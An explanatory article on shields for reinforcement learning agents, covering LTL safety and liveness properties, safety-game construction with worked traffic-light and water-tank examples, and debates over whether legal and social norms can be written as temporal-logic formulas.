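# Which behavioural norms can be enforced as safety properties by a shield

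## Learning agents, traces and norms

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers have applied this method to driving, manufacturing and finance. An agent that learns this way will try some actions it should not, which is a problem if it moves among people. One remedy is a shield, a component between the agent and the world that allows an action only if the agent can still keep a given rule afterwards, whatever happens next. The rules in textbook examples are mostly physical. For example, a drone must not hit a building, and a water tank must not run dry.

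Philosophers and lawyers use the word "norms" for the rules people live under, including traffic laws, promises and good manners. Several research groups have asked whether a shield could also make a learning agent follow norms. A shield can enforce only one logical kind of rule, called a safety property. Some norms are easy to express as safety properties, some lose part of their meaning, and some cannot be expressed this way at all. To tell these cases apart, we need a model of the agent, a language for describing its behaviour over time, and a small vocabulary for norms.

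### An agent and its environment

A delivery robot is waiting at a kerb with a parcel. The customer's door is across the road, with a traffic light in between. At every step the robot observes its current state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the same loop with a drone that delivers packages in a south-west wind. The command "north" moves the drone north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it north-east.

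The usual mathematical model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from s to s′ when the agent takes action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot came to be at the kerb.

Suppose the robot has two actions, *wait* and *go*. If it waits at a red light, the light turns green with probability 0.3 at each step and otherwise stays red. If it goes, it is on the road one step later and at the door one step after that, whatever the colour of the light. Arriving at the door gives a reward of 10, and every earlier step gives a reward of −1. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state. The best policy has the highest expected return, where the return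 is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of discounted rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

With γ = 0.9, driving across on red returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Always waiting for green returns about 3.1 on average, because each wait loses a point and delays the 10 points. The best policy therefore crosses on red. The agent has learned correctly from a reward that leaves out the traffic code. A designer could subtract points for crossing on red, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that such penalties don't guarantee compliance, even after training, when the agent follows the best policy it has learned.

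Stating a rule about the light requires a term for it in the model. A labelled MDP adds a function L that assigns each state a set of atomic propositions, short statements such as *red* or *road* that are true there. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, assume that some other technique supplies the labels, for instance software that detects objects in camera images. A program can also compute the labels when the agent enters a state. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that this helps when there are infinitely many states.

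Some models label pairs of a state and an action instead of states alone, as *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) does. The choice matters for norms such as a traffic rule that requires a robot to wait at a red light, because the state "at the kerb, light red" is the same whether the robot is about to wait or to go.

### Traces and the language of time

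A run of the robot produces a trace, the sequence of labelled states and actions that it went through. A lawful delivery might look like this, with *parcel* meaning that the parcel is on board and a missing *red* meaning that the light is green:

{kerb, red, parcel} wait → {kerb, red, parcel} wait → {kerb, parcel} go → {road, parcel} go → {door} → {door} → …

When a run stops, its last state repeats forever by convention, so every trace is infinite and the same definitions cover all runs.

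A trace omits some of what happens in a run. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a map of six regions, where two different routes produce the same sequence of labels. Any rule that refers only to labels must treat the two routes alike. If a robot's model has no label for wheelchair ramps, no formula can separate runs in which the robot blocks a ramp from runs in which it does not.

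The standard language for rules about traces is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, evaluated from the trace's first position. The table gives five short formulas in words and shows whether each is true of two traces: the delivery above, and a run in which the light never changes and the robot waits at the kerb forever.

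| Formula | Read aloud | Delivery | Endless wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| X red | at the next step, the light is red | true | true |
| G ¬(road ∧ red) | always, the robot is not on the road while the light is red | true | true |
| F door | eventually, the robot is at the door | true | false |
| parcel U door | the parcel stays on board until the robot is at the door | true | false |
| parcel W door | the parcel stays on board until the robot is at the door, if it ever is | true | true |

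"Until" is stricter in LTL than in everyday English. The formula p U q ("p until q") is true when q holds at some position and p holds at every position before it, so q has to happen. The weak until, p W q, is true if p U q is true or if p holds forever. "Eventually" and "always" can both be defined using U. "Eventually p" is "true U p", and "always p" is "not eventually not p".

Operators can also be nested, as in G(r ∨ X g), an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought shields to reinforcement learning. This formula means that at every position, either r holds now or g holds at the next step. If r stands for "the light is not red" and g for "the robot is not on the road", the formula becomes G(red → X ¬road), which means that whenever the light is red, the robot is off the road one step later.

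### Safety and liveness

The rules "never be on the road while the light is red" and "deliver the parcel eventually" differ in whether an observer can tell, after finitely many steps, that the robot has broken them. If the robot breaks the first rule at its eighth step, an observer who has watched those eight steps can tell, because nothing the robot does later can make the rule true of this trace. An observer can never tell this for the second rule, because however long the robot has waited at the kerb, it could still deliver the parcel.

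*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both sides of this contrast, treating a property as a set of allowed traces. A property is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning that no infinite continuation can turn into an allowed trace. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into an allowed trace. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) calls a beginning that cannot be continued into an allowed trace a bad prefix. The bad prefixes of G p, "always p", are exactly the finite sequences with a position at which p fails. F p, "eventually p", has none as long as p remains possible, because any finite sequence can be extended with a step at which p holds, which makes the formula true. The robot that waits for ever violates F door, but not at any particular step. A shield works by preventing bad prefixes,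 so it has nothing to block when a rule has none.

The word "safety" can be misleading here because it describes the form of a rule, not whether the rule prevents danger. "Never play music after ten in the evening" is a safety property, while "Eventually call an ambulance for the injured cyclist" is a liveness property, however urgent the call is.

Safety properties can cover a period of time as well as a single moment. Alshiekh and colleagues give the invariant that a water tank never drops below one litre, but also the rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. An observer can check the valve rule only by remembering when the valve opened. Könighofer and colleagues include "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" among the safety properties of their drone. Although this sounds like a demand for something good to happen, the time limit makes it a safety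 property, because an observer can identify a violation once thirty minutes have passed without arrival.

Many rules are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. Consider "The parcel stays on board until the robot is at the door". Any beginning in which the parcel falls off on the way is a bad prefix. A trace in which the parcel stays on board forever but the robot never reaches the door also violates the rule, yet has no bad prefix. This strong until combines parcel W door, which is a safety property, with F door, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. The safety half consists of all traces that have no bad prefix for the original property. For "eventually, the door", that half contains every trace, so enforcing it alone excludes no behaviour.

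Some safety properties can be recognised from their formulas. Kupferman and Vardi report a sufficient test due to A. P. Sistla, by which a formula is a safety formula if its only temporal operators are G and X once all negations have been moved inward to stand directly before atomic propositions. Descriptions of the "safety fragment" of LTL are sometimes looser than this. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, also allows F, which cannot be right in general because F door is a liveness property. The error does not affect the paper's results, because the formulas its method produces from norms contain only G and X as temporal operators.

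### Norms

Neufeld and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning, describe norms as "rules defining ideal behaviour" and give an ethical example (help an injured person), a social one (keep to the right lane when not passing) and a legal one (stop at a red light). Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies such rules, starts from obligation, writing O(p) for "p is obligatory". p is prohibited if its opposite is obligatory, O(¬p). Many authors write F(p) for "p is forbidden", but O(¬p) avoids confusion with the F that means "eventually". In the simplest sense, p is permitted if it is not prohibited, ¬O(¬p).

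Permission in a second, stronger sense is an explicit licence that makes an exception to an obligation. For example, a city might ban robots from cycle lanes but permit them there when the pavement is closed. An agent cannot violate a permission in either sense, so a robot that may use the cycle lane does nothing wrong by staying out of it.

Most norms are conditional. The conditional obligation O(p|q) means that p is obligatory when q holds. For example, O(wait | kerb ∧ red) is the duty to wait at the kerb when the light is red. When q is true, the plain obligation O(p) follows, a step that logicians call factual detachment. The robot violates O(p|q) at any point where q is true and p is not. When the light is green, the norm is not in force, so the robot complies with it whatever it does.

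All these are regulative norms, which direct behaviour. They often depend on constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, parking across a dropped kerb counts as blocking a wheelchair ramp. A robot with a duty not to block ramps needs this constitutive norm to determine that the duty forbids parking there.

Norms also differ from physical constraints in that they "define ideal rather than actual behaviour", as Neufeld and colleagues put it in the paper on restraining bolts. If a wall beside the pavement physically constrains the robot, no action in the MDP takes the robot through it, so the probability of passing through is zero and no trace contains that event. The red light does not change the transition probabilities, so the robot can still drive onto the road, and in some traces it does.

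A norm still applies after an agent breaks it. A robot that has run one red light must still stop at the next, and a robot parked across a ramp violates the duty to keep the ramp clear for as long as it stays there. The truth value of a safety formula, however, does not reflect violations after the first. Once a trace has a bad prefix, G ¬(road ∧ red) is false of the whole trace, whether it contains one violation or a hundred.

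Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that it is worth keeping agents able to violate norms. Their examples include a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that refuses the command "forward" because a car is running the red light. They warn against turning norms into constraints merely because a digital environment makes this easy. People could lose basic rights, and institutions would lose the evidence of badly made norms that disobedience provides. The argument from rights carries little weight for a parcel robot, but the argument from emergencies carries more, because whoever writes a rule seldom foresees every case in which following it does harm.

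A shield turns a norm into a constraint, so a shielded robot cannot run a red light, even to save a few seconds on a delivery. For many norms this is all that anyone wanted, but for others it may distort the norm or leave out the part that mattered. The question is which norms keep their meaning when written as safety properties. Neufeld and colleagues asked whether the existing tools of safe reinforcement learning can direct normative behaviour and answered "affirmative, albeit with qualifications". Most of the difficulty lies in those qualifications. A computer can decide, if sometimes slowly, whether a given LTL formula is a safety formula, but whether it still matches the original norm is open to argument, and the answer depends on the kind of norm.

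## The game that a shield solves

Once a rule is written as a safety formula, a program can compute the shield for it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the program takes the formula and a simplified model of the environment, solves a game between the agent and the environment, and returns a list of allowed actions for every situation the agent can meet. A norm can be enforced this way only if each of these steps works for it.

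### The formulas that go in

Sistla's test, which admits only the temporal operators G and X, applies to formulas in negation normal form, where negation appears only directly before atomic propositions. Formulas must be converted to this form first because moving a negation inward can change the operator. For example, ¬G p becomes F ¬p, which fails the test, while ¬F p becomes G ¬p, which passes.

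The test is stricter than it needs to be. The syntactic safety fragment is the set of formulas recognisable as safety formulas by their shape. It also allows the weak until operator W and the release operator R, but not F or U. The formula q R p means that p holds up to and including the first position where q holds, or for ever if q never holds. Each operator can express the other; for example, p W q is the same as q R (p ∨ q).

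Despite these restrictions, the fragment can express every safety property that LTL can. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) proves this. (Its abstract swaps until and release, but the definition in the body is right.) A 1992 proof was only a sketch, and so little known that *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) still listed the question as open.

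Papers on shields give conflicting descriptions of the fragment. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) allows only X and G. This is too narrow because X and G alone cannot express "parcel W door", the rule that the parcel stays on board until the robot is at the door, if it ever is. An engineer can get round this by adding a label *visited*, which is true from the first arrival at the door onwards, and requiring G(parcel ∨ visited).

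In their paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues err in the other direction by allowing F. They call the fragment "U-free" but list F among its operators, even though they define F p as "true U p", so any formula containing F also contains U. Zhu and colleagues also require formulas without U and define F through U, so their fragment excludes F.

Neufeld and colleagues' algorithm itself writes formulas of only three shapes, where a and b stand for labels, i for the conditions before an action and n for the conditions after it:

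- G ¬(a ∧ b), for a combination of labels that the agent must never meet;
- G(a ∧ b → (i ∧ X n)), for an action that the agent must take when a and b hold;
- G(a ∧ b → ¬(i ∧ X n)), for an action that it must not take then.

Moving the negations inward turns ¬X n into X ¬n and introduces no new operator. All three shapes therefore fit even the narrow description.

### From formula to game

The program first translates the formula into a deterministic safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels and action at each step of the trace and updates its state. "Deterministic" means that the current state and input determine the next state. Some states count as safe, and a trace satisfies the formula exactly when the machine never leaves them.

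For G(red → X ¬road), the rule that the robot is off the road one step after a red light, the machine only has to store whether the light was red at the previous step. That takes two safe states and an error state. If the light was red and the machine now reads *road*, the trace so far is a bad prefix, and the machine enters the error state and stays there.

The second ingredient is the abstraction, a finite model of the environment. It is also an automaton, and it must accept every trace that the real environment can produce, though it may accept others. This lets a designer shield an agent whose real environment has infinitely many states or unknown probabilities. The abstraction omits probabilities, so a light that turns green with probability 0.3 becomes a light that may turn green. Könighofer and colleagues add that a designer can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the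 temperature or the drone's destination.

The program then runs the two automata side by side, and each pair of their states is a state of the safety game. In every round, the environment picks the next labels, the agent answers with an action, and both automata advance. The agent loses if the automaton for the formula reaches its error state. If the automaton for the environment reaches its error state first, something has happened that the abstraction ruled out, and the agent wins regardless of what follows. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such outcomes into a "paradise state".

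Without that last rule, the program would have to find a strategy even for environments that the designer has declared impossible. The rule also means that the guarantee holds only as long as the real environment follows the model.

The robot at the kerb, under the rule G ¬(road ∧ red), shows how much the model matters. If the abstraction lets the light turn red at any step, a robot that sets off on green will be on the road one step later, when the light may be red. Setting off is never safe, so the shield keeps the robot at the kerb for ever. If every green phase in the abstraction lasts at least two steps, the robot may go at the first green step, because the light will still be green when it is on the road.

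The two cases have the same norm and differ only in their model of the light. The wording of the formula also matters, because G(red → X ¬road) concerns the light at the moment the robot sets off, and it lets the robot cross on green under either model.

### The winning region

A car that is speeding towards a cliff has not yet broken the rule against driving over it, but beyond a certain point the brakes no longer help. Alshiekh and colleagues use this example to show why a shield has to plan ahead. It must keep the agent out of every state from which the environment could later force a violation. The states that remain form the winning region, and the program finds them by elimination:

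W₀ = the safe states of the game

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states g in Wᵢ such that, for every choice l of labels by the environment, the agent has an action a with δ(g, l, a) in Wᵢ

Here δ(g, l, a) is the game state that follows g when the environment picks l and the agent answers with a. The first round removes the states from which the environment can force a violation in one step, the next round removes those from which it needs two steps, and so on. The sets can only shrink and the game is finite, so eventually a round removes nothing. The set W that remains is the winning region.

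W contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe for ever. From any state that a round removed, the environment has a move that leads to a state removed earlier, whatever the agent answers. It can repeat this until play reaches an unsafe state. From any state in W, the agent can answer every move of the environment in a way that keeps play in W, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

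Könighofer and colleagues do the same computation starting from the unsafe states and work backwards to collect the "dangerous" ones. In their drone example, one cell beside a building is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east. They also let the agent move before the environment, so a single action has to be safe whatever the environment does next.

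The shield follows directly from W. In game state g, after the environment has shown the labels l, the allowed actions are

λ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is in W }.

As long as play stays in W, this list is never empty. If the initial state lies outside W, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues see no practical remedy except to lower the requirements. The designer therefore finds out before the agent takes its first step if the agent cannot be guaranteed to keep a norm.

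### The hot-water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a storage tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. When the inlet valve is open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second, and when it is closed, none does. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and to spare the valve it must hold every new setting for three seconds. As a formula:

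G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) ∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The shield computed from the game lets the agent open the valve only at level 93 or below and close it only at level 4 or above. Both limits follow from the worst case. With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) and 2 litres (2 in, none out) per second. An agent that opens the valve must keep it open for three seconds, in which the level can rise by 6 litres. The highest safe level in whole litres is 99, and 99 − 6 = 93. With the valve closed, the level can fall by 1 litre per second, or 3 litres over the three seconds it must stay closed. The lowest safe level is 1, and 1 + 3 = 4.

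The elimination procedure gives the same numbers without this reasoning. When the agent has just read the level and must set the valve for the next second, a position consists of the level, the valve's setting, and the number of seconds (0, 1 or 2) for which the agent must still keep that setting. With levels from 1 to 99, this gives 594 safe positions. The table shows the levels at which the procedure eliminates positions.

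| Valve | Seconds it must still stay so | Round 1 removes | Round 2 removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 | 1 | none |
| closed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| open | 1 | 98, 99 | none |
| open | 2 | 98, 99 | 96, 97 |

Round 1 removes the position where the tank is at level 1 and the valve must stay closed, because one second of outflow empties the tank. Round 2 removes the position where the tank is at level 2 and the valve must stay closed for two more seconds, because the environment can then bring about the position removed in round 1. Round 3 removes nothing, because an agent that is free to switch the valve can always open it when the level is low and close it when the level is high.

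Nine positions are lost. Closing the valve at level 3 could lead to level 2 with two seconds to go, which is one of the nine, so "close" is missing from the list at level 3 and appears at level 4. Opening it at level 94 could lead to level 96 with two seconds to go, so "open" is missing from the list at level 94. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues built has 602 states, and they too found that all but a few are winning.

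The two thresholds apply only when the agent switches the valve. If the valve has already been open for three seconds, the agent may leave it open for another second at any level up to 97. Varricchione and colleagues rewrite the tank's shield as conditions on the past that determine when each action is available, but they apply the thresholds at every step. Read literally, their version can leave the agent with no available action. For example, the agent might open the valve at level 93, and the level might rise to 95 within a second. The agent then cannot keep the valve open, because the level is above 93, or close it, because three seconds have not passed.

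### One most permissive shield

Many shields would keep the tank safe. One might hold the level near 10 and another near 90, and a designer who picked one would be making part of the agent's decision for it. In a safety game, the designer doesn't have to pick, because the union of all winning strategies is itself a winning strategy.

To see why, suppose that the agent switches between the low-level and high-level strategies as it likes. Whenever it takes an action that either strategy allows, that strategy could continue safely from the next state, so the next state is in the winning region. The agent therefore never leaves the winning region, where every state is safe. The argument works for any number of strategies, but not for duties without a deadline, since an agent that keeps switching between two good plans may complete neither.

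*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) calls this union the most permissive shield, and it is unique. The list λ describes the same shield, because λ allows every action that keeps play inside W. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, for each action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which taking the action would leave a non-zero probability of violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

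This is attractive for norms because the shield does not favour one lawful action over another, so the agent can learn whichever earns the most reward. But the shield is only as permissive as its abstraction allows, which is why the robot got stuck at the kerb.

The result also holds for only one game at a time, so a designer cannot compute a shield for each norm separately and let the agent take the actions that all of them allow. In the tank, a shield for the water level alone would let the agent open the valve at level 97, because the agent could close it again a second later at 99. A shield for the three-second rule alone would also allow this. One second later, however, the water-level shield allows only "close" and the three-second shield allows only "open", so no action satisfies both. Brorholt and colleagues therefore allow two strategies to be combined only if they share at least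 one action in every state. The safe course is to join the norms into one formula before solving the game, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the four parts of the tank's rule.

### Before the choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of allowed actions to pick from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen. It passes on a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. Both use the same winning region.

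Preemptive shields suit learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have such versions. A post-posed shield works with any agent, even one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. The difficulty is assigning the reward. If the agent proposes to cross on red and the shield makes it wait, the designer can punish the proposal or credit it with the reward for waiting. An agent that receives credit has no reason to stop proposing to cross. Punishment discourages the proposal but does not guarantee that it will disappear from the final policy. In either case the agent may not have learned to wait on red, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

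The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Only the version of the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. In the tank experiment, learners with and without a shield both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it significantly faster.

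When a shield has memory, the environment's state alone may not determine which actions the shield allows. For example, whether the agent may close the valve depends on when it last opened it, which the water level does not show. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner observe the shield's internal state along with the environment's. The environment and shield together then form an ordinary MDP for the learner, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges.

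### What the computation costs

Varricchione and colleagues state that building a shield takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula and linear in the size of the abstraction. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) shows where the two exponentials come from. The standard translation first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states for the same reading. For a formula of length n, it can have about 2ⁿ states. To make it deterministic, the program builds a second automaton whose states are sets of states of the first. This one can have 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. Solving the game afterwards only takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions.

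As of 2024, it was still an open question whether the second exponential can be avoided when the task is only to decide if a winning strategy exists. Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, claimed to prove that exponential time is enough. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, claimed to prove that the problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Arteche and Hermo (2024), in *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL*, reported that both proofs were wrong. Artale and colleagues found that exponential time is enough for formulas with only the temporal operators X and G, which include every formula that Neufeld and colleagues' algorithm produces.

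These worst cases are a poor guide to simple norms. If a formula only restricts which labels may occur together at a single step, as G(q → p) does, its automaton has one safe state and one error state, however large the rest of the problem is. Almost all the computation then comes from the abstraction. It grows only linearly with the size of the abstraction, but the abstraction itself grows exponentially with the number of things it tracks. Ten yes-or-no labels allow about a thousand combinations and thirty allow about a billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the largest models current methods can handle are roughly the latter size.

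## What it means to write a norm as a temporal formula

A shield guarantees that the agent satisfies a formula. If the formula misstates the norm, the shield will enforce the misstatement just as reliably. Before relying on a shield to enforce a norm, someone therefore has to show that a formula about what happens can represent a norm about what ought to happen. Logicians have argued for more than a decade over whether LTL can do this, partly because they mean two different things by "representing" a norm.

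In their paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit representations of a norm. An explicit representation uses an LTL operator that means "it is obligatory that". Formulas built with it would behave as obligations do in deontic logic, so negating one would give a permission. An implicit representation is a formula that is true of exactly the traces on which the agent does not violate the norm, and nothing in it needs to mean "obligatory". For example, if a robot has a duty to wait at a red light but drives across, an explicit formula would be true of its trace because the duty applied to it the whole time, while an implicit formula would be false.

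A shield needs only an implicit representation of a norm, because it uses the norm only to keep the agent out of forbidden traces. The best-known argument against using LTL for norms, however, is about explicit representation.

### The Privacy Act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, makes the argument with a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian privacy law. It has three sections:

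- Section 1 forbids collecting personal information, unless a court order authorises it.
- Section 2 makes it a defence against illegal collection to destroy the personal information before accessing it.
- Section 3 forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose that a company without a court order collects both kinds at once, then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information but does not permit it. Because the company was never permitted to collect personal information, section 3 forbade it to collect medical information, and it has broken the Act. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all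 of them agreed without hesitation.

Governatori uses G to translate prohibitions when writing the Act in LTL, so "collecting personal information is forbidden" becomes G ¬personal. Permission in the simplest sense, the absence of a prohibition, becomes ¬G ¬personal, which is equivalent to F personal.

A first attempt along these lines breaks down at once. When there is a court order, the prohibition G ¬personal and the permission F personal contradict each other. And the condition that should trigger section 2, "collecting is forbidden and the company collects", becomes G ¬personal ∧ personal, which is false of every trace. Governatori removes the contradiction by adding the exception to the condition of the prohibition. For section 2, Governatori introduces an operator ⊗ for compensation. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ holds from now on, or if φ fails at some position and ψ holds there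 or later. The result is four formulas:

| | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | Without an order, collecting personal information is forbidden, and destroying it compensates for a violation |
| N2 | order → F personal | With an order, collecting personal information is permitted |
| N3 | G ¬personal → G ¬medical | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information |
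| N4 | F personal → F medical | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information |

On the company's trace, *order* is never true, *personal* and *medical* are true at step 1, and *destroy* is true at step 2. N1 is true because the destruction follows the violation. N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true because the company collects personal information, which makes the "if" part false. N4 is true because the company collects both personal and medical information. All four formulas stay true at every later step. Under this translation the company has complied with the Act, but the lawyers say it has not. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, used a similar example to criticise tools that check business processes with temporal logic.

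The trouble comes from F, because "F personal" means that the company will collect personal information, not that it may. Under N2, a company that obtains a court order and then decides not to use it has broken the Act. Governatori mentions in a footnote that N3 and N4 together make F personal and F medical equivalent, and calls this harmless for the paper's purposes. But a company that illegally collects personal information, destroys it unread and never collects medical records then makes N4 false, although Governatori's own legal analysis counts it as compliant to a lesser degree. The four formulas therefore wrongly classify both of these companies as violators, in addition to classifying a company that did break the Act as compliant.

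Governatori accepts that F is a poor fit for permission and that the example defeats only "a particular formalisation", but argues that nothing better is available. If a prohibition is G ¬p and a permission is the absence of a prohibition, then a permission is ¬G ¬p, which is equivalent to F p. Permissions cannot be left out either, because statutes contain rules like section 3, which make the prohibition of one act depend on whether another is permitted.

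Governatori also points out that the paradox does not depend on time, since it arises in Standard Deontic Logic, the textbook logic of obligation. In that logic, an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one legally acceptable state. A compensated violation leads to a state that is still acceptable, so the violation itself counts as permitted.

### Three formulas for the same Act

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) replied in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* by asking which runs the Act as a whole allows, instead of translating it sentence by sentence. They wrote one formula for each legal status a run can have.

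- Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬order ∧ ¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

Every run is exactly one of fully compliant, weakly compliant or violating. If a run is not fully compliant, the company collects information at a step where it has no order. The run is violating if any of that information is medical, or is personal and never destroyed. Otherwise, the company collected only personal information without an order and later destroyed it, so the run is weakly compliant.

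The company in Governatori's example collected medical information without an order, so its run is violating, as the lawyers said. The two runs that N1 to N4 wrongly classify as violating are now compliant. The company that leaves its court order unused is fully compliant, and the one that destroys the data and collects no medical information is weakly compliant. A longer survey by Alechina and colleagues, in the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Journal of Applied Logics, 2018), repeats the argument and adds that one can define either the runs that obey a norm or those that violate it, since each formula is the negation of the other.

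This settles the narrower dispute by showing that LTL can separate lawful from unlawful runs of the Privacy Act exactly where lawyers do. But no part of the three formulas means "permitted". Section 3 of the Act refers to a permission to collect personal information, which Alechina and colleagues replaced with *order* in the formulas. This substitution is correct only because a court order is the sole ground for permission in section 1. If parliament amended section 1 to also allow collection with the person's consent, the effect of section 3 would change without any change to its wording. In the formulas, somebody would have to replace all six occurrences of *order* with *order ∨ consent*, including the ones that concern only medical data.

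The writer of the formulas also has to interpret section 2. In the current formula, a single destruction makes up for any number of earlier collections, even if the company destroyed only one file out of five. The formula also doesn't express "before accessing it" separately, but includes it in the label *destroy*. Alechina and colleagues say that ¬read U destroyed would have been closer to the Act, and that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction. They kept the simpler version for easier comparison with Governatori's formulas.

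Governatori had already dismissed this approach as "useless" for two reasons. People must work out which norms are in force, and when, before they can say which runs violate them. And if they derive the specification from a system's compliant runs, checking that system against it will always succeed, so the check gives no information.

Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the Act, not from the behaviour of some company, so the complaint about checking does not apply to the reply. A new company, or a robot, can fail the check. The complaint about legal reasoning is accurate, but "useless" is too strong. Once somebody has done the reasoning, a shield can apply the result at every step for as long as the law stays the same. Neufeld and colleagues use a program, rather than a person, to do this reasoning in a deontic logic.

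How much work this takes depends on the law. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, studied the US rules for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as specified in a second rule, which waives the test for source plasma. These two are easy to merge into a single rule that requires a test for every donation that is not source plasma. A third rule requires banks to use a screening test kit when they test for hepatitis B. Whoever merges the rules has to notice that this one covers only the tests required by the first rule, so a bank that chooses to test source plasma anyway may use another method.

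The full text of the hepatitis rule has six exceptions, some with qualifications of their own, and one rule can be an exception to several others. Dinesh and colleagues warn that merging the rules can produce an obligation exponentially larger than the original rules, so they prefer to keep them separate. In their extension of LTL, each rule is labelled as an obligation or a permission, and one rule can refer to what follows from another. This gives permissions the place that Governatori wanted for them, but the result is no longer ordinary LTL. A trace checker can work with such a language, but a program that computes shields from plain LTL would still need the merged version.

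### Why no operator can mean "obligatory"

Governatori's example left open whether a cleverer translation could succeed where G and F had failed. Neufeld and colleagues proved that none can, if the translation is also supposed to track compliance. Write Ob(p, q) for the LTL formula that a successful translation would produce. The proof has four premises:

1. Ob(p, q) directly represents the statement "p is obligatory when q".
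2. A trace satisfies Ob(p, q) exactly if it complies with the obligation O(p|q), which means that it has no position where q is true and p is false.
3. There is at least one obligation with which at least one trace complies.
4. No trace can violate a permission.

Take an obligation O(p|q). By premise 3, some trace complies with it, and by premise 2, that trace satisfies Ob(p, q). By premise 1, ¬Ob(p, q) represents "p is not obligatory when q", which means "not-p is permitted when q". By premise 4, the trace cannot violate this permission, so it complies with the permission. Neufeld and colleagues infer that the trace also satisfies ¬Ob(p, q). But no trace can satisfy both a formula and its negation, so at least one premise is false. Neufeld and colleagues give up premise 1 because they want to keep the link between formulas and compliance.

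Premise 3 is almost impossible to deny. The pointless duty to wait whenever you are waiting, O(wait|wait), is enough to make it true.

The last inference in the proof needs a stronger version of premise 2. As Neufeld and colleagues state it, the premise links truth and compliance only for obligations, but the inference also applies that link to the negation of an obligation. With the stronger premise, a shorter argument makes the role of permissions clearer. No trace violates a permission, so ¬Ob(p, q) is true of every trace. Ob(p, q) is then true of no trace, so no trace complies with any obligation, which contradicts premise 3.

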